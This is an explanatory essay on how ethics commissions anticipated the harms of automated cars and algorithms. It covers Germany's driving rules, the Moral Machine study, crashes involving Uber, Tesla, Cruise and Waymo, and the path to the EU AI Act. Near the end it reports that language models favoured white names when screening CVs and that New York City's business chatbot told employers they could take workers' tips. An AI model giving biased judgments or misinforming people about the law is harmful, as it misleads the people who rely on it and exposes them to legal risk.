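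The commissioners accepted the ruling but argued that programming a car is different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. They compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk.

Suppose that in one country cars face 30 situations a year in which they must hit either one person or a group of three, and the group is in the car's path half the time. If the cars never swerve, they kill 15 × 3 + 15 × 1 = 60 people. If they always hit the single person, they kill 30. Anyone equally likely to be in any of these positions is twice as safe under the second program. But that program kills 30 people who were alone, up from 15, so someone who usually walks alone would be in more danger. The commissioners dealt with this by limiting their argument to programs that lower every road user's risk equally, a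 condition that real traffic may seldom meet.

The commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths. Some thought it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. That view is hard to reconcile with the ruling, since the passengers on the hijacked plane were also already in danger. The commission asked for further studies.

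Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, discussed such cases in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. He said that if a child appears in front of a car on a narrow mountain road, programmers must not decide to send the driver over the edge, and the car should brake as hard as it can. He also thought a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

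Parts of these rules became law. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), gave human life the highest priority and banned any weighting by personal characteristics when lives are at risk. It took effect that July. The European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. Neither text settles whether a car may hit one person to spare several.

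### The Moral Machine

Three months before the commission's first meeting, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked the public the same kind of question. Their website, the Moral Machine, showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The user chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group of up to five characters, or swerve and kill another. Each session had thirteen scenes. The program varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were in the car or on the road.

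*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than for old ones, so users spared the young in about three of every four such choices. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

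The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and strongest in a group of mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

Awad and colleagues compared these results with the German rules. Users agreed with Rule 7, but their preference for saving children clashed with Rule 9. The researchers did not think governments had to follow public opinion, but they predicted a strong backlash the first time an automated car sacrificed children. They also admitted that the users had chosen to take part and might not represent their countries.

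The main objection is that the website didn't let people choose to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States similar questions, but gave some of them that option. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when they could. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and old people equally, as Rule 9 requires. Most people still wanted cars to save more lives rather than fewer, which is the question that divided the German commission.

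In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not the third. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The website had also let users set a slider for each factor, with equality in the middle, and 585,531 did. They still favoured the young, but not people of high status. But the sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left them. Both methods suggest that the public does not want cars to judge people by sex, fitness or status, and the disagreement is mostly about age.

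Other critics object to how people have used the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises researchers who treat the answers as a test of whether software behaves morally, although the experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a proposal to work out each participant's preferences, average them and let the car choose the option with the highest score. If 90 per cent of people prefer one outcome and 10 per cent the other, such a car would follow the majority every time, not nine times in ten. *What should AI see?* (2022) cites the philosopher Jason Millar's view that the person in the car, not the manufacturer, should choose between their own life and a child's. The German commissioners also disliked the idea of a programmer deciding when a driver should die, but a setting that sacrificed the child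 would probably break Rule 9.

### Choices on real roads

No published crash investigation appears to have found that an automated car had to choose between victims. In the best-known fatal crash, in Arizona in 2018, the software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Awad's team argued that nobody knows how often even human drivers face such choices, because people who died cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. Evidence from automated cars should be better, since the EU rules require them to record every emergency manoeuvre and collision.

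Developers generally do not program answers to dilemmas. The software in an automated car typically compares many possible paths several times a second, gives each a risk score based on the likelihood and severity of a collision, and follows the path with the lowest score. Most of the safety comes before an emergency, from keeping a distance and slowing down where parked cars could hide a child. In an emergency, the usual response is to brake hard, which is also Lütge's answer.

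Defenders of dilemma cases reply that software still has to divide risk between people when no crash is inevitable. Suppose cars pass between a cyclist and a truck 100 million times a year. If they keep to the middle of the lane, 200 hit the cyclist and 200 hit the truck. One in ten cyclists who are hit dies, and one in a hundred truck collisions kills a passenger in the car, so 20 cyclists and 2 passengers die. If programmers move the cars closer to the truck, 100 hit the cyclist and 600 hit the truck, so 10 cyclists and 6 passengers die. Total deaths fall from 22 to 16, but the passengers' risk of dying triples.

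None of these cars faced a dilemma, but somebody still decided how much danger passengers should accept to protect cyclists. Dilemma cases help people see that this is a moral decision. The Moral Machine's data are little help in making it, because every death in its scenes was certain and programmers deal with small probabilities. The commission's fifth rule, under which cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, is more useful, though it doesn't specify how much extra risk passengers should bear.

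The fear that cars would choose whom to hit by age or sex looks more like a false alarm than an averted harm. German and EU law now forbid such choices, but manufacturers had little reason to build cars that made them. The fear that cars would put their passengers first was better founded. In October 2016, a Daimler safety manager told an American car magazine that the company's cars would save their occupants. Daimler then denied that this was its policy.

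In its rules, the commission kept dilemmas in proportion. It told designers to prevent them and conceded that its textbook cases assumed information no car yet had. But in the discussion that follows the rules, it devoted about four of eighteen pages to choices between lives and a single paragraph to how a car should return control to its driver.

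## Automated driving on the road: drivers, companies and safety records

In March 2018, nine months after the German commission reported, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software misinterpreted the scene and relied on the driver to respond to the emergency, but the driver was not watching the road. The handover from software to driver was central to the crash, and the commission had discussed it only briefly.

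### The Uber test car

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at about ten at night, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car approached at 45 miles an hour with one Uber employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

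The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. At that speed, a car braking hard on a dry road stops in about 30 metres. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing the road away from marked crossings. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

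Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of the crash, and its braking system avoided the pedestrian in seventeen of them.

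The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber, which had no effective measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise kept two, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

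Uber's car did not meet two rules of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving: rule 17, against abrupt handovers to the driver, and rule 19, on reaching a safe condition without human help. The rules did not bind anyone in Arizona, but they described the safeguards the car lacked, so this is close to an *unheeded warning*. The reasoning behind the rules was weaker. The commission objected to abrupt handovers because drivers who might face one could no longer benefit from the automation, and did not mention that drivers might be looking at their phones.

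Rule 16 requires that it always be clear whether the car or the human is in charge. In Tempe it was clear, and the operator knew that watching the road was her job, but she did not keep watching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation". Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Her paper is first in the commission's bibliography, but the commissioners cited it only on the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

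### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber's operator was a paid employee supervising the car on a test route, whereas Tesla asks its customers to supervise their own cars. Its Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver is supposed to watch constantly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas had driven into parked emergency vehicles.

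By April 2024 NHTSA's staff had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. In the largest group, 211 crashes, a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. The staff could tell how long the obstacle had been in view in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

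In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update. The update added more alerts and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Crashes continued, and the following April NHTSA began a second inquiry into whether the update was enough.

The commission had worried about the opposite danger, that assistance systems would order drivers about, which it thought incompatible with human autonomy. Regulators have since pushed Tesla towards a system of this kind, which withdraws a function from drivers who ignore its instructions. Switching off a convenience is arguably milder than the commission's example of a car that refuses to start.

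Drivers' excessive trust in Level 2 systems is therefore a *miss* with little excuse. A Tesla driver had died in Florida in May 2016 when neither he nor Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road. That October, as the commissioners were starting work, Germany's vehicle authority warned Tesla owners to stay attentive and asked the company to stop using the name Autopilot. The authority belongs to the ministry that appointed the commission. The commission focused on Levels 4 and 5, which made sense for a body looking ahead but left out the cars people were buying.

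It is harder to judge the rules on handover from Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, describes these cars as very rare.

The question of who pays has reached the courts. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

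In August 2025 a Miami jury valued the losses at US$129 million and held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, making its share about US$43 million. The jury also awarded US$200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July.

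The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no basis because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek.

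In Rule 10, the commission predicted that accountability would move from motorists to manufacturers. It was definite about this for driverless cars, but where human and machine share the driving, it only raised the question of how to divide responsibility. The Miami jury had to decide that question, and it assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver.

Tesla's more advanced system, sold as Full Self-Driving, also needs constant supervision. NHTSA has been investigating how well the system works when its cameras have poor visibility. In 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, which is usually the last stage before a recall.

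### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the usual response was to pull over to the kerb. The car did so with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

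Cruise employees met with regulators the next day and showed them a video of the crash. Lawyers whom Cruise later hired to investigate found that connection problems had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that the employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

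In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a US$1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a US$500,000 fine. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

The commission had not considered that a company might conceal what its cars had done. It wanted manufacturers to send the errors they identified to a public catalogue of dangerous scenarios, and rule 8 called it desirable for an independent agency to process the lessons learned. The agency would have helped only if it could obtain the data itself, because companies could leave errors out of the catalogue.

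Germany does not appear to have created the agency, even though the government had an action plan for the rules. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* dates the plan to 23 August 2017. The 2021 driverless-car law gave the federal vehicle authority the right to demand data from the cars. But that authority also licenses these vehicles, so an accident may call its own decision into question.

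Britain is closer to what the commission wanted. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame, though the government does not plan to have the Act fully in force until 2027. The United States has had such a body, the NTSB, since 1967. It does not assign fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a damages suit, which makes it easier for companies to be frank with it.

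The NTSB can only recommend changes, however. After the Tempe crash it asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests automated cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March but did not make the assessments compulsory. In 2021 it instead ordered companies to report crashes, and Cruise later broke that order.

### Fleets without drivers

The cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel are Level 4, the level that interested the commission most. They have obstructed other people without hitting anything, a problem the commission did not discuss.

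By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had passed a school bus while its stop sign was out and children might be crossing. Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 cars that December, but the district reported further violations, and the NTSB began investigating them in January 2026. The agency is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

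In December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a person in a control centre to confirm. So many requests came in at once that they queued up, and cars stood still at junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

Remote staff do not usually steer the cars. A car that cannot make sense of a situation sends them a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and uses the answer to plan its own path. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said that its cars received such help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Waymo says that remote help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, and that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. But both companies' cars relied on a limited number of people who could be needed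 everywhere at once.

The commission's report does not mention emergency vehicles, school buses or remote staff. It mentions power failure once, in passing, as something a car might cause by crashing into the grid. The commissioners did warn that digital control of road traffic would make society more vulnerable to system failures, but this warning is too general to count as a *hit* because they did not specify what would fail or who would suffer.

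Rule 19 may even have encouraged the wrong behaviour. It tells an automated car to put itself into a "safe condition", which engineers usually take to mean pulling over or stopping. Cruise's car was trying to do that when it dragged the woman, and a car that stops in front of a fire engine protects only its own passengers. The commissioners saw that the term needed defining and asked for a harmonised definition. The German law of 2021 went further by requiring the stop to be as safe as possible for other road users too. It also requires a named human supervisor who can switch a driverless car off or approve a manoeuvre remotely.

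Yarin and Anand (2026) take this criticism further in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*. They both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, and argue that the industry measures only whether its cars crash. A ride can go badly wrong for passengers, or for people the car passes, without a collision.

### Are driverless cars safer than people?

Under rule 2, authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. The best evidence comes from Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human drivers on similar streets.

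| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts every such crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The advantage varies with the type of crash, since a careful car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes instead of 169.

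The figures for serious crashes rest on very few events. Waymo had about 3 over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Chance could plausibly produce a count of 3 if Waymo's true average over that distance were anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8. The real reduction is therefore probably between 85 and 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for crashes that people do not report to the police. Based on a national estimate, it assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 to 74 per cent.

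In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurance institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to the same problem. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, a figure very close to Waymo's own.

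The two comparisons give different results for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, the largest reduction in any of its five areas, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the lower figure may be due to inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If police in one city record fewer minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

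Critics also point out that both comparisons come from places with hardly any snow and leave out motorways, which account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They add that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo replies that its figures also count injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. That is a good answer, since the reductions for airbags and injuries are the same.

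A more fundamental complaint is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. No public data allow a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

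Death rates are even harder to compare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be e to the power of −1.09*n*/100,000,000, which falls below 5 per cent at 275 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit stopped traffic. Every death lengthens the distance required, whoever caused it. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes.

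This makes rule 2 difficult to apply, because authorities must decide on a licence before a fleet has driven the miles that would justify it. The problem is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The commission asked how much safer a system would have to be for society to accept it, and which methods would give reliable confidence, but answered neither question. On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars pass the test on city streets in mild weather. This evidence does not cover its competitors, most of which do not publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

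### Cars that learn

Rule 18 depends on the difference between *learning* and *self-learning* software. A learning system is trained during development, on examples such as labelled pictures of pedestrians, and doesn't change once the car is on sale. A self-learning system keeps changing while the car is in use, so two identical cars gradually come to behave differently. In 2017 some cars already adapted their handling to their driver in this way. The commission banned only self-learning systems from safety-critical uses, until they had proved safe enough.

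Automated driving has since come to depend much more on machine learning. Older systems had separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movements and choosing a path, and engineers wrote many of the rules that connected them. An end-to-end model uses one neural network, trained on a vast number of recorded drives, to turn camera images into steering and speed commands. Tesla has used such a model in Full Self-Driving since 2024. Waymo also builds its system around a large learned model, but adds a separate check on the paths the model proposes.

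These are not learning systems in the commission's sense, because the network in each car does not change while the car is driving. The conditions in rule 18 therefore barely apply to them. The fleet as a whole does learn, because cars send back recordings of difficult situations, engineers retrain the network on them, and every car receives the new version over the air. The cars therefore all change together, rather than diverging from one another as the commission worried they would, and a mistake in an update reaches the whole fleet within days.

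Retraining can also make a network worse at something it used to do well, and such faults are hard to find in advance. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous error on average once every five million miles. A one-million-mile test would have an 82% chance of missing it, but a fleet that drives five million miles a week would make the error about once a week. Companies therefore rely mostly on simulation, where they can repeat rare situations thousands of times, but only situations they have thought of or recorded.

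In Europe, manufacturers need approval for updates that affect the characteristics covered by a car's original approval. American law lets manufacturers certify their own cars, so they decide whether to release a new version. Waymo says it tests every new version against fixed criteria before release. However, its published crash rates combine all versions, so they don't show whether the latest version is better than the one before it.

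The danger that rule 18 addressed has not materialised, probably because engineers also prefer software that stays the same after they have tested it. The problem with today's models is instead that nobody can read their rules. An inspector could search an older system for the instruction to stop for a school bus, but an end-to-end model may contain no such instruction, and the only way to find out whether the car will stop is to test it with school buses. The same applies to the commission's rules about whom a car may hit, which it expected programmers to write down.

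## 2018–2019: Commissions on algorithms before the arrival of chatbots

By 2018 software was making people uneasy outside cars as well. It was helping officials and companies decide which school a child attended, where the police patrolled and who got a loan. Between May and July of that year New York City, the European Commission and the German government each appointed a body to advise on such systems, and all three reported in 2019. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after the last of the reports, an unusually early test of the three bodies' foresight.

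### New York's task force

A 2018 city law required the mayor to convene experts on the automated systems that city agencies used. He appointed 20 volunteers. About half were officials from the police, schools, social services and other agencies, and the rest were academics, campaigners, lawyers and a lobbyist for the local technology industry. They had to advise on how a person could get an explanation of a decision that a computer had helped to make, how the city could tell whether a system treated some groups worse, and what it should do for people who had been harmed. The law did not cover systems run by private companies, and the city did not have to follow the advice.

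The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) recommended a central office to guide city agencies. The office would help them identify the most important systems, based on factors such as the effect on a person's liberty or money and how easily anyone could explain the result. Agencies would then check those systems for differences in outcomes and error rates between groups. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report proposes none.

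The members also spent months arguing about what counted as an automated decision system. The law defined the term so broadly that it might have covered a clerk's use of a spreadsheet to add up a column. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it wouldn't miss any important systems, while others thought this would make the dangerous systems hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. They never agreed on another definition, and proposed ranking systems by priority instead.

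The worst dispute was over access to information. In April 2019, eleven months after the mayor had appointed them, two members complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) that the city had not identified "even a single system" to the task force. The members had designed a form for agencies to describe each system, but the city made them drop it. Officials cited privacy and security. The two professors replied that nobody could weigh those concerns without basic facts about real systems, and warned that a report based on hypothetical examples would be too abstract to use. Testimony published by BetaNYC, a civic technology group, adds that officials often arrived with the agenda already written.

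New York City eventually showed the members of its task force four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a city spokeswoman who pointed to these examples and to an "overwhelming consensus" on the recommendations. The task force admits in its report that it sometimes reached consensus by making a recommendation more general. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a rival report from the AI Now Institute, gives the critics' history of the process.

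The mayor created a post for an algorithms officer, but Rashida Richardson dismissed it as a gesture, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Since 2022, a city law has required agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year, which is roughly the information the members had needed at the start.

### The EU's expert group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 including industry lobbyists, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) drew more than 500 comments, and the final text followed in April 2019.

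The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and turned this into seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, attention to society and the environment, and accountability. It then broke these down into a long list of questions for developers. Both the requirements and the questions were voluntary.

The members had first asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops the two proposed, among others, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI that hides that it is AI. Industry representatives objected to the term, and the group dropped it from the text. The uses stayed in as "concerns" to be weighed against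 other things. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that industry had dominated the guidelines and that they no longer contained anything non-negotiable. Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, gave much the same account to Klöver and Fanta, and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as the main opponent.

Metzinger called the exercise "ethics washing", meaning that companies debate ethics to put off laws. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* records that he also thought the text was the best in the world on its subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, backed him, but was hardly neutral, since he had helped write passages that the group left out.

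Academics, as well as industry, were responsible for cuts. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as systems intelligent enough to become independent of people. Metzinger thought these risks unlikely but too serious to ignore. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to resign if the section stayed, and the group reduced it to a footnote saying that some members consider such risks possible and many others consider them unrealistic.

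### Germany's five levels

Germany's Data Ethics Commission had sixteen members, including the federal data protection commissioner, the head of the consumers' federation and the president of the main industry federation. The government gave it a year and a list of questions about data, algorithms and AI. The commission concluded that AI was only one kind of algorithmic system and that most of the ethical questions were the same for all such systems (Data Ethics Commission, 2019). It argued much more firmly than the EU group for the need for law, which it thought ethical principles could not replace.

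Its best-known idea was to match the rules to the danger. BfDI, the data protection commissioner's office, describes a five-level scale running from systems that need no special control to systems that the law should ban in whole or in part. At the second level, operators would have to be open about the system and accept checks afterwards. At the third, a regulator might have to approve a system before use. At the fourth, which could include credit scoring by a dominant agency, the regulator might monitor the system continuously through a live connection.

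Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), a German technology industry association's response to the commission's report, objected that the commission had found a potential for harm even in a drinks machine's algorithm, and predicted needless bureaucracy. The commission did use that example, but to illustrate the lowest level of potential harm, where no special rules apply. Bitkom had a better case on the middle levels, since much of the cost of such a scheme depends on how many ordinary systems fall into them.

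### Bias, opacity and appeal

All three bodies warned that systems might be biased and that people might be unable to find out how a decision was made or challenge it effectively. These warnings took only moderate foresight in 2018, when Australia was still sending out unlawful welfare debt notices. But they were specific, and new cases of these problems soon followed.

The government cancelled England's school exams in the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in every subject. A formula then calculated a set of grades for each school, based largely on its results in previous years, and assigned them to pupils in rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one. On 13 August pupils learned that the formula had lowered 39 per cent of the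 A-level grades their teachers had predicted. Teachers' predictions counted for more in small classes, which were more common in private schools. The proportion of private school grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. After four days of protest the government agreed to use the teachers' grades instead.

Ofqual had checked the results for bias between groups, much as the New York task force had advised, and had found no new bias. Its appeals process was a greater failure. Pupils could not appeal on the grounds that a grade did not reflect their ability, and only schools could submit appeals.

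Some of the evidence of bias in hiring comes from experiments. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put names typical of white or Black Americans, and of men or women, on otherwise identical CVs, and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured the white names in 85 per cent of the tests and the women's names in only 11 per cent. The models were freely available ones, not employers' own tools, so the results are better evidence that such bias can occur than of how often it does.

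A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year and to publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results on 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Private employers are therefore left to settle a question of definition like the one the task force argued over.

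### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* reports that, within months of publishing its guidelines, the expert group also suggested considering a compulsory assessment for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The European Commission's first plan for a law, in February 2020, divided AI into high-risk systems and everything else. Two ethicists from the expert group protested in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the European Commission had ignored its own experts. The German government wanted more levels of risk, as its own commission had advised.

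The AI Act, proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses. High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and much police work, require risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight. Some other uses only require disclosure that AI is involved, and the rest carry no special duties. The preamble cites the expert group's seven requirements. The German commission's influence is harder to prove, because European regulators already graded medical devices by risk.

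The Act came closer to Metzinger's red lines than the guidelines did. It bans social scoring, and it bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The only red line it leaves out is the one on weapons, because the Act does not cover military uses.

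In 2026 the EU postponed the largest part of the Act, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

| Duty | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | February 2025 | In force |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Disclosing chatbots and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | In force |
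| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and exams | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |

According to tuenews (2026), breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. As an example of an exemption, heise online's *AI Transparency* gives an AI-generated Christmas card, which needs no label if it is shared only among friends.

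The postponed duties cover the uses that the 2019 bodies understood best. The bodies' warnings about hiring and credit therefore count as *unheeded* for at least another year, although data protection law, including Article 22 of the GDPR, gives people in the EU some rights in the meantime.

### What came after ChatGPT

Both European bodies judged a system by how it was used. That works for a program that sorts job applicants, but not for a general-purpose model, which can write a love letter, rank CVs or produce computer code for a thief, and whose developer may not know which it will be asked to do. The European Commission's bill of 2021 had the same gap. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added a chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful, which they identify mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The gap was a *miss* by the commissions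 of 2019. Metzinger's lost section would not have filled it, since that section concerned independent or conscious machines, not general-purpose products.

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to advise businesses. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that it was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The law that created the task force covered systems that help agencies make decisions, so a chatbot that misinforms business owners might have fallen outside even that broad definition.

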